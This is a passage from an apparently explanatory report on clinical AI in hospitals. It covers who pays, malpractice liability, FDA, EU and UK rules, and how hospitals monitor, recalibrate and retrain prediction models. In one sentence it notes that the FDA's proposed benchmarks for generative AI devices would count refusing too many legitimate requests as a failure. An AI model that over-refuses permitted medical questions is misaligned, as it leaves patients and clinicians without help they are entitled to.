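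There are few direct observations of a tool's use rising or falling. At Penda Health, clinicians resolved more red alerts after managers began coaching them. At one NHS trust, use stopped overnight when the supplier went bankrupt. Neither change involved a better explanation or a more accurate model.

### Who pays

US insurers pay separately for few AI tools. Medicare, the federal insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based on the diagnosis. A hospital that buys a sepsis score gets no extra payment for using it, so it recovers the cost only if the score shortens stays or prevents costly complications.

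Some AI tools do qualify for payment. In 2020 Medicare agreed to a temporary extra payment of up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's stroke software. Since 2021 US clinics have had a billing code for eye screening in which software reads the photographs on the spot. But a billing code doesn't guarantee wide use. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found about 67,000 claims for an AI analysis of the coronary arteries and about 15,000 for diabetic eye screening. Other AI procedures with codes had far fewer. Claims leave out tools that hospitals pay for themselves, so they understate total use.

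Each method of payment has a drawback. A fee per scan rewards a clinic for running the software even on patients who won't benefit. A fixed payment per stay gives the hospital little reason to buy a tool whose benefits come years later, when the patient may have a different insurer.

The NHS paid for its chest programme with central grants, originally £21 million, or about £318,000 per trust. The government has promised another £20 million to reach every trust in England by 2029. According to Nuffield Trust, the evaluation found the software cost-effective, with lower overall costs than in the period just before its introduction. The health gain, measured in quality-adjusted life years, was negligible, so the financial case depends almost entirely on the savings. Those are uncertain because trusts had incomplete records of what installation cost. Clinicians and IT staff did much of the work,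 managing the project alongside their usual jobs, and in some places their inexperience delayed the launch.

### Who answers for harm

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) describes a "double bind" in US malpractice law, in which doctors are responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Neither choice automatically makes a doctor liable, because the patient must show that the care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided and that this caused the harm. The AI's output is one piece of evidence about what was reasonable.

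An AI finding that a radiologist overruled can be powerful evidence in a malpractice suit. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave US adults a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the radiologist had overruled an AI system that flagged the bleed and 50% when the AI had also missed it. Real juries hear experts and deliberate, so the effect's size could differ in court.

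In LungIMPACT, the software classed the X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist's report did not for 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. A lawyer could use the software's flag against the radiologist in any of these cases. The radiologist could reply that most disagreements with the software did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so acting on every flag would have meant many unnecessary scans.

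In the NHS, a trust is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, and a state-backed scheme covers the claims. This reduces the financial risk to individual doctors, but Ramsay and colleagues found that senior clinicians still asked who would be accountable for a missed condition, a question the training did not address.

Hospitals can also be liable for their own decisions, such as using a tool on patients it was not designed for or ignoring a known fault. How the FDA authorized a device affects how hard it is to sue the maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims against a device's maker. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device that the FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one, the route eCARTv5 took. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed US decisions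 in 2024 and found few that concerned AI and physical injury, so lawyers still have to argue largely from cases about older software.

A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who sues the maker has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Member states must apply the rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will have to decide what level of safety patients are entitled to expect, since every screening model misses some tumours and a miss will not by itself prove a defect.

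## What do regulators require?

Unlike a court, which examines a product after it has harmed someone, a regulator can examine it before the first sale, but only if the law counts it as a medical device. Much of the software that doctors use either falls outside that definition or belongs to a category of devices for which the regulator has chosen not to enforce its rules.

### When software is a medical device in the United States

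The US defines a medical device by its intended use. The definition covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" (quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*), as well as software for treating or preventing disease. A language model sold for diagnosing rashes is therefore a device, while the same model sold as a general assistant usually isn't, even if doctors often ask it about rashes. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), some makers avoid explicit medical claims to avoid FDA oversight.

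In 2016 Congress also exempted some decision-support software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a test or monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
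- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

Image classifiers fail the first condition no matter how explainable they are, and chatbots for patients fail the third. Risk scores are harder to classify. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee thought the guidance went beyond the law. The FDA replaced it in January 2026 with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

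Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain how fine the FDA's new distinctions are. The FDA will not require authorisation for a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will require authorisation if the score predicts an event within the next 24 hours or uses genetic variants with no established relevance. It isn't clear where the cutoff is between a day and several years, but eCARTv5, with its 24-hour horizon, needs authorisation.

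The FDA applies what it calls enforcement discretion to the tolerated scores. It doesn't intend to act against makers who skip review, but it has not declared the scores exempt and can change its mind. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency used to be too strict with some low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. They also note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment.

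The fourth condition gives makers a reason to explain their software, but a plain-language description of the inputs and the algorithm, with a summary of the general approach, can be enough to meet it. Makers don't have to show that doctors who read the description catch the software's mistakes, and in Jabbour's experiment heat maps gave clinicians little if any protection against a biased model. The FDA does count automation bias and time pressure as reasons to doubt that a doctor can review a recommendation. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single aerospace article from 2004. The citation is poor, but the newer medical experiments support the concern.

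Under the exemption, a readable risk score can reach patients without any outside check of its accuracy, while an opaque model needs FDA review. The FDA examines accuracy but has no general rule that a device must explain each prediction. From January 2025, a separate federal rule required vendors of certified EHR software to disclose how they developed and tested the predictive tools they supply. The health department proposed dropping that rule in December 2025.

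Software can also stay in use for years without review. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model from 2018 onwards, but the FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in April 2024, when it allowed Prenosis to sell Sepsis ImmunoScore. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than EHR vendors for models that do the same job.

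### Clearance, and changes agreed in advance

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the product less safe or effective. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, this route often requires no clinical trial.

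A low- or moderate-risk product with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The FDA then sets conditions for that type of device, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

The first device of a type may therefore have better evidence than its successors. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018, screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Its maker had tested it prospectively in 900 patients at primary care clinics and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. A later product needs only to be equivalent to it. Comparing each device with the one before it can also lower standards over time. If the first has a sensitivity of 90% and reviewers accept a loss of up to three points each time, the fourth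 successor could be at 78%. Reviewers can prevent this by holding every product to a fixed target.

Updates can require a new submission too, which suits a device that rarely changes, such as a hip implant, better than a model that its maker retrains every year. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises in advance, lets a maker update a device within set limits without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The guidance applies to all three routes. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled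 Medical Devices* (2026).

The maker of a deterioration score might plan to retrain it annually and release the new version only if neither sensitivity nor PPV has fallen in any age group on a fixed set of recent admissions. It could then install each passing version without a new submission, but would need one to offer the score for children. FDA guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change falls outside the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

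How well a plan works depends on what its tests measure. The Transpara update did better on cancers found at screening but not on interval cancers. It would have counted as a clear improvement under a plan that measured only cancers found at screening.

### What a cleared device has shown

FDA clearance means that reviewers accepted the maker's evidence for a stated use, but it doesn't establish that the product will be accurate at another hospital or that patients do better with it. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) makes this point to doctors using the same figures as Lunde's search, which found only three devices with evidence on patient outcomes.

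Many AI devices have no publicly reported clinical performance study, let alone an outcome trial. In 2025 Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public files of 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study in 505 of the files and a statement that none had been done in 218. Of the 505, only 41 included a prospective study and 12 a randomised one. The FDA may have seen more evidence than these short public summaries contain, and a program that only sharpens an image doesn't need an outcome trial. But hospitals have to base their decisions on the public information.

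Recalls give some idea of how often problems surface after clearance. A team that included Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University found in 2025 that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them repeatedly, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. This suggests that validation may prevent some recalls, though others concern ordinary software faults that a study of accuracy would not have caught.

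### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Congress designed none of these routes for software that can discuss any topic. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither final nor draft guidance. It proposes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington thinks formal policy may be months or years away.

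There are hardly any generative AI medical devices to learn from. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the fullest account of the FDA's discussion paper, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath, so whether it counts as such a device depends partly on the definition.

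The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the software acts: it may give neutral information, point the user to an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The paper's own examples show how the second axis works:

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
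|---|---|---|
| Points the user to an action | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would not consider advice less directive just because it included "talk to your doctor." It would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, as well as missing an emergency. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat can begin with neutral information and gradually become directive.

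Testing before sale would have two stages, which the FDA models loosely on how doctors train and qualify. The first would benchmark the finished product rather than the language model inside it. The ten proposed elements include recognising emergencies, calculating doses for patients with poor kidney function, expressing uncertainty, and giving stable answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. Refusing too many legitimate requests would count as a failure. The FDA identifies contamination and saturation as problems with public benchmarks. It also wants graders to be independent of the maker, even when the grader is another language model.

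The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms: a test on stored patient data, a silent trial, conversations with actors trained to play patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. But the first two forms would miss much of what can go wrong with a chatbot aimed at the public. In the Oxford study, about half of the drop in accuracy depended on what people did with the chatbot's answers, which a silent trial hides from them.

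The most contested idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if makers monitor their products more closely after sale. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a product on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

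Monitoring after sale catches failures only once patients have encountered them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. A test on 3,000 cases before sale has a 95% chance of producing at least one example. After sale, clinicians who review 500 random conversations a month will take two months on average to find their first. If the chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, about 200 people will have received dangerous advice by then. That number depends on the share of conversations reviewed, one in 200, and not on how rare the mistake is. Relying on monitoring in place of testing before sale is easier to defend for a chatbot that advises on poison ivy than for one that advises on insulin.

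Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with this trade. The agency has offered a similar one in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to accept it in practice. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### Who should carry the burden?

The FDA had received more than 500 conflicting comments by the time RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported on them in *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. The Chamber fears that makers will otherwise design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. It also wants the grid to guide how much evidence a maker needs without becoming a new legal classification, and it prefers tests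 of specific tasks to general claims of "competency".

The Chamber also opposes treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it. That is reasonable for tools that prepare questions for a later appointment. But users in the Oxford study were poor at telling which of a chatbot's suggestions were correct, so most people probably can't check advice the way a doctor might. Giving advice straight to patients adds risk because no competent reviewer sees it first.

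*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. According to Healthcare Dive, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring rules in its response to an earlier FDA request, and said that existing quality requirements were robust. Both sides would rather not take on more of the work. Developers know when the model changes and hospitals know what happened to the patient, so making either one solely responsible will leave it without information it needs.

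Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. These models would still be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts backed the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, from AEI, the think tank where Gottlieb works, argues that classifying advanced tools as devices could keep them out of the EHR altogether.

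A hospital that builds its own model can fit it to its own patients and see their outcomes, which reduces the danger of dataset shift. But it would be judging its own product. The proposal for lighter rules also does little for a small hospital with no developers, unless it can use a model built elsewhere, which would weaken the argument for those rules.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

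The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) allows a hospital to make and use its own device without the usual certification if it has a suitable quality system, keeps the device in-house and can justify its claim that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

Commercial makers face a fuller procedure. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. In these classes, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices) must check the maker's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark and be sold. The maker must evaluate clinical evidence and keep collecting it after the product goes on sale, but the MDR does not generally require a randomised trial.

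The 2024 AI Act classes an AI device as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. The maker must then also use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, examine the data for bias, and build in automatic logging. A notified body can check both laws' requirements in one procedure. As with a PCCP, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't trigger a new one.

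The Act requires a system to be transparent enough for staff to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this requires an interpretable model. The oversight rule also relies heavily on staff being aware of automation bias, although training did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from planted errors.

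The EU AI Act gives patients only a limited right to an explanation. The right covers certain decisions based on high-risk AI, and only for listed uses, which include emergency triage and eligibility for public health services. Medical devices in general are not on the list, so if software scores a woman's mammogram as low risk, the Act gives her no right to an explanation.

EU data protection law also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. A doctor's decision normally isn't solely automated. However, in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. A patient might one day make the same argument about a risk score that staff follow almost automatically.

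An amendment in 2026 postponed the Act's device duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They may never apply directly, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would take devices out of the Act's direct rules and let the Commission add similar requirements to device law later. The revision would also move some software into lower risk classes. The European Parliament planned a vote for December 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, must also agree before the law changes.

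Device makers and the trade group MedTech Europe support the move because they see the two laws as duplicating each other. The laws use different tests for when an update is big enough to need a fresh assessment, so a maker may have to analyse each update twice. Notified bodies also need extra expertise to check the AI requirements, and they are already a bottleneck.

The argument against this change is that the MDR has no specific rules on unrepresentative training data or automation bias, which have caused several of the best-documented failures of clinical models. If the Commission were slow to write replacements, breast-screening software could face fewer AI-specific duties than software that sorts job applications. Duplicate paperwork is a good reason to merge the two procedures, but the replacement rules would have to start on the day the old ones stop applying to avoid leaving a gap.

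### Great Britain asks about value separately

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device rules derive from the EU law that the MDR replaced, and they put much diagnostic software in the lowest class, where makers can declare compliance themselves. The regulator, the MHRA, has long planned to raise the class of such software. It also accepts many products with a CE mark. In its AI Airlock programme, makers and regulators work out how to test products that don't fit the existing rules well.

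A different body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises the NHS on whether a product is worth using, which device clearance does not cover. In September 2023 it assessed AI for chest X-rays in people whom family doctors had referred with possible lung cancer, found too little evidence and called for more research. The government had announced its fund for such software about three months earlier and went ahead with it. NICE's caution looks justified now, because LungIMPACT found that the software sped up reports but did not clearly shorten the time to diagnosis.

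### Does regulation delay good tools or let weak ones through?

Evidence of delay comes mostly from people with an interest in lighter rules. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that makers have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation. According to UC San Diego, health systems hesitate to adopt software without FDA approval when they can't tell whether it counts as a medical device. Notified bodies in the EU have commonly told the Commission that certification takes 13 to 18 months. These accounts are plausible, but none measures how much the delays harmed patients.

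Breast screening better illustrates how requiring every product to improve outcomes could keep out a useful one. Transpara was on sale for years before the MASAI trial reported its main result in 2026. If regulators had required proof that it reduced interval cancers, it would still be off the market, because the reduction in MASAI was not statistically significant. But Transpara passed the trial's non-inferiority test and saved radiologists much of their reading.

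The recalls, the sparse public files and the chest X-ray software that changed little for patients are evidence for the other side. The *JAMA* report described in Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* recommends wider FDA oversight and better ways to measure whether tools work in patient care.

The best-documented weak tool, the first version of Epic's sepsis model, spread without FDA clearance, which suggests gaps in coverage at least as much as lenient reviewers. These gaps also explain how both complaints can be true, because makers who submit their products bear the cost and delay, while others avoid both by limiting their claims or fitting the exemption. The January 2026 guidance increased the number of makers who can avoid review. When a hospital buys a risk score from one of them, the hospital's own silent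 trial may be the first test by anyone other than the maker.

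## How is a model kept reliable after it goes live?

A silent trial lasts a few months, but a hospital may then use the model for years while its patients, treatments and equipment change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model is therefore valid only for a limited time, which is usually unstated.

Some models suddenly stop being usable. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version of Epic's sepsis model because COVID-19 was setting off too many alerts. Andrew Wong and colleagues later found the same surge across 24 US hospitals. As the pandemic arrived, patient numbers fell by 35% but alerts rose by 43%, so staff got more than twice as many alerts per patient. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so the extra alerts weren't all false, but the hospitals had set their thresholds for far fewer alerts.

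Other models become less accurate over years. EuroSCORE, a 1999 formula for estimating the risk of death after heart surgery, came to predict far more deaths than British hospitals recorded, because surgery had improved. Its developers published a replacement in 2012.

### What staff can see, and when

| What staff can check | How soon | A fault it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
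| Inputs | Within minutes | The laboratory starts reporting lactate in a different unit | Whether the predictions are now wrong |
| Outputs | Within minutes | Alerts double overnight | Whether the model or the patients changed |
| Accuracy | Once the outcome is known: a day for deterioration, 30 days for readmission, up to two years for interval cancers | Most flagged patients turn out to be well | Whether the model failed or treatment worked |

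A common test on inputs is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. Staff divide an input into groups and compare each group's share of patients now with its share in the training data:

index = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 30% of patients in the training data had a lactate result, and the hospital then starts testing more patients on arrival, raising the share to 60%. The population stability index is 0.3 × ln(0.6/0.3) + (−0.3) × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change, so someone should check whether having a lactate test still raises the model's estimate of sepsis risk.

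The index can be high for an input that hardly affects the predictions. It can also stay at zero while the model fails, because it doesn't measure outcomes. The heart surgery score would have become inaccurate even if the patients had stayed the same, because their chance of survival changed. Checking one input at a time also misses new combinations, such as young patients with abnormal results that only old patients used to have.

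Accuracy is harder to track because it varies by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 during that period. A manager who saw only the worst few weeks might have concluded that the model was failing.

Control charts, which factories have long used to detect production faults, help staff distinguish a lasting decline in a model's performance from a temporary dip. Staff update a statistic as results arrive and investigate when it exceeds a set limit (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*). In a CUSUM chart, a common type, the statistic is a running total of shortfalls in performance.

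Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients a week, and 40% of flagged patients deteriorated in the silent trial. Each week, staff subtract the number of flagged patients who deteriorated from 40, take off another 2 to allow for small fluctuations, and add the result to a running total, which can't go below zero. They investigate if the total passes 25. If the PPV falls to 34%, the total grows by about four a week and passes the limit after about seven weeks. A single week with 34 or fewer true alerts would be weak evidence of a decline, because chance produces one about every eight weeks even when the model is fine.

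This chart leaves out patients the model failed to flag, and an average can hide a decline in one group. Feng and colleagues compare it with two stricter checks. One tracks PPV, and the corresponding figure for unflagged patients, separately in chosen groups. The other tests whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group. Stricter checks can detect trouble sooner, but splitting patients into groups leaves fewer in each and makes alarms due to chance more likely. An alarm from the strictest check may also mean that the model was always poorly calibrated for some small group, not that it has got worse.

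### When successful treatment looks like a bad forecast

A more serious problem is that the chart can make a model appear to be failing because its alerts work. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients flagged each week would deteriorate without extra help. Once the alerts go live, doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those 40 deteriorations. The hospital records the other 20, so the PPV appears to be 20%, although the forecast was right for 40 patients. The chart's running total would pass its limit in the second week.

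The hospital would see the same record if the model had got worse, only 20 patients would have had the predicted outcome without treatment, and the treatment had no effect. The PPV is 20% in both cases, but the hospital should keep the model in the first and probably replace it in the second.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that prompt the most effective treatment may look the least accurate, and clinicians may stop trusting them. Good accuracy isn't reassuring either if a prediction can bring about its own outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that stay accurate after deployment and still harm patients. It also finds that when a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk after deployment, this can be a sign that it is benefiting them.

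### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct solution is to hide some alerts at random. If the hospital hides one in ten, after 1,000 flagged patients it has 100 whose doctors saw no alert. About 40 of those 100 deteriorate (40%), compared with about 180 of the other 900 (20%). The hospital learns both that the forecasts are still good and that the alerts help. The 100 patients are enough to rule out a true rate of 20% without alerts, because the 95% confidence interval around the 40% runs from about 30% to 50%.

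In this example, 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated because the hospital hid their alerts. The real number would usually be lower, since nurses and doctors would notice some of these patients without an alert, but the measured benefit of the alerts would then be smaller too. Hiding alerts is easiest to defend when a tool is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Once the hospital has good evidence that it does, hiding alerts means knowingly withholding useful information. The hospital could hide only alerts just above the threshold, where the expected harm is lower, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

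Hospitals can also randomise whole wards, so that each doctor sees alerts for all of their patients or for none. Balcarcel and colleagues favour these trials but warn that they can be expensive or unethical, and may take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

Without randomisation, analysts can use flagged patients whom doctors did not treat. If doctors treat four out of five patients of a certain type, each untreated one counts five times, to stand in for the others. This fails if doctors treat everyone of that type, or if they choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looks. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) develops a CUSUM chart that can run on data from only the patients who received standard care. It limits false alarms even when the model and doctors' reactions to it change. But it works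 best when the patients for whom the model has declined most remain in the standard-care group, and it assumes that outcomes are known immediately.

A different kind of model avoids the problem by predicting the outcome under each treatment. For the flagged patients above, it would predict a 40% risk without treatment and 20% with it, and the recorded 20% would match the second prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues note that developers should ideally train such models on data from randomised trials, which rarely exist for the relevant treatment.

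Any hospital can at least record whether staff acted on each alert. If PPV fell mainly among patients whose doctors responded, successful treatment becomes a more likely explanation, though not a proven one, because doctors respond more often to some kinds of patient than to others.

### Adjust, retrain or switch off

Before changing a model that seems to be declining, staff should check its data. If the laboratory has changed a unit, they need to convert the values, and the model itself may be fine. Otherwise there are four main responses:

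| Response | When it suits | What it takes | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Staff get more alerts than they can handle, or too few | Recent counts of alerts and missed cases | Wrong risk estimates or poor ranking |
| Recalibrate | Risks are too high or too low, but the ranking is still good | A modest number of recent outcomes | Poor ranking |
| Retrain | The inputs now relate to the outcome differently | Many recent cases and a new silent trial | Bad labels, or outcomes that the alerts have altered |
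| Withdraw | The model may be causing harm and nobody can fix it quickly | Someone with the authority, and another way to do the work | The original clinical problem |

The smallest change that corrects the fault is usually best, because any larger change creates a model that the hospital has to test again. During the COVID-19 surge, a higher threshold would have cut the number of alerts within hours, but it would also have missed more patients. The heart surgery score consistently overstated risks, so it needed at least recalibration. Retraining it on recent operations could also have accounted for some risks having fallen more than others.

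Few hospitals seem to plan any of this in advance. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 review, suggests that models in clinical use often have no updating strategy. Hospitals also need a plan for withdrawing a model. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, urges buyers to agree in advance on how to spot a failing device and who has the authority to switch it off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Without such an agreement, a night nurse who sees absurd scores may have nobody to call. A screening programme that has cut its second readings also needs to find enough radiologists to resume them before it can switch the software off.

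### How retraining can make a model worse

If the hospital retrains the model on the records above, it will learn that patients of this kind have a 20% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, it will then stop flagging them, doctors will stop giving the extra treatment, and the share who deteriorate will return to 40 in every 100. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as "updating away useful signals". Recalibration on the same records has the same effect. The next retraining may restore the alerts, but only after more patients have deteriorated.

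The error can also go the other way and never correct itself. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When the developers retrain the model on such cases, the prediction for similar patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital will never find out, because none of them receives it.

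The example is invented, but the same risk applies to any model used to decide who gets treatment. A hospital can reduce the risk by retraining the model on patients whose alerts the hospital hid from clinicians, or by including treatment in the model. It should at least compare the old and new versions on the patients whose predictions changed most, and have a clinician consider whether treatment could explain the change.

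### When the supplier changes the model

A hospital may not control when its language model is updated. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that 85% of those had tools from third parties. They describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure covered only tools integrated with the EHR. On that narrower measure, the 2025 figure is 61%, just under double the 2024 rate.

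A new version of a model can disrupt work even if it is more capable. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on programming problems. The share of answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code, though the code itself might have been just as good. In a hospital, a program that copies a dose from a model's answer into a form could fail if a new version formatted its answers differently.

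An updated model can also make new mistakes even when its average score improves. Suppose a hospital keeps 300 checked cases, and the current version gets 15 wrong. The new version corrects 12 of those but gets nine others wrong. Its total falls to 12 errors, but doctors who have learned where the old version tends to fail won't expect the nine new ones. Someone has to read those nine before the hospital switches versions. The same version can also give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should run each case several times with both versions.

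A hospital can ask for a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of changes and allows a temporary return to the previous version after an update. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so a contract can only delay a change. The software should also record which version produced each output, or the hospital won't be able to link a run of errors to an update.

Once a model that generates text goes live, there is often no outcome to compare its text with. Hospitals can track how much clinicians edit draft notes, a measure that is easy to collect and available immediately. But fewer edits could mean either that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them closely, so someone still has to check a random sample of notes against recordings or patient records.

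### Which hospitals test their models

The newest national figures on local testing come from the 2024 survey analysed by Chang and colleagues. Of US hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data and 74% had tested some for bias. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models:

| Hospitals that tested all or most models | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
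|---|---|---|---|
| All with predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a larger system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the market-leading EHR | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using another EHR | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The overall share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023, and the share testing for bias rose from 44%, but independent hospitals, 44% of which tested for accuracy in 2023, did not see the same gain. Headlines sometimes understate testing by leaving out hospitals that tested only some of their models. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that fewer than half of hospitals with such tools checked them for bias in 2023, whereas Chang and colleagues found that 73% had checked at least a few of their tools.

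The survey may also overstate local testing. Its questions referred to data "from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could count a test done mostly on patients at its system's largest site. The survey also didn't define an adequate test. Hardly any hospitals said they did no testing, but 15% didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy and 21% didn't know whether they had tested for bias, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) added the same questions about generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues' analysis of that survey covers adoption but not testing.

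The American Hospital Association warns in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to keep measuring how AI tools perform, and that many have not deployed the tools as a result. Small hospitals also have too few patients to detect a decline quickly. If a hospital flags ten patients a week instead of 100, the chart described earlier will take about 70 weeks to detect the same decline. Pooling data with similar hospitals would shorten the wait but could hide a fault that affects only one of them.

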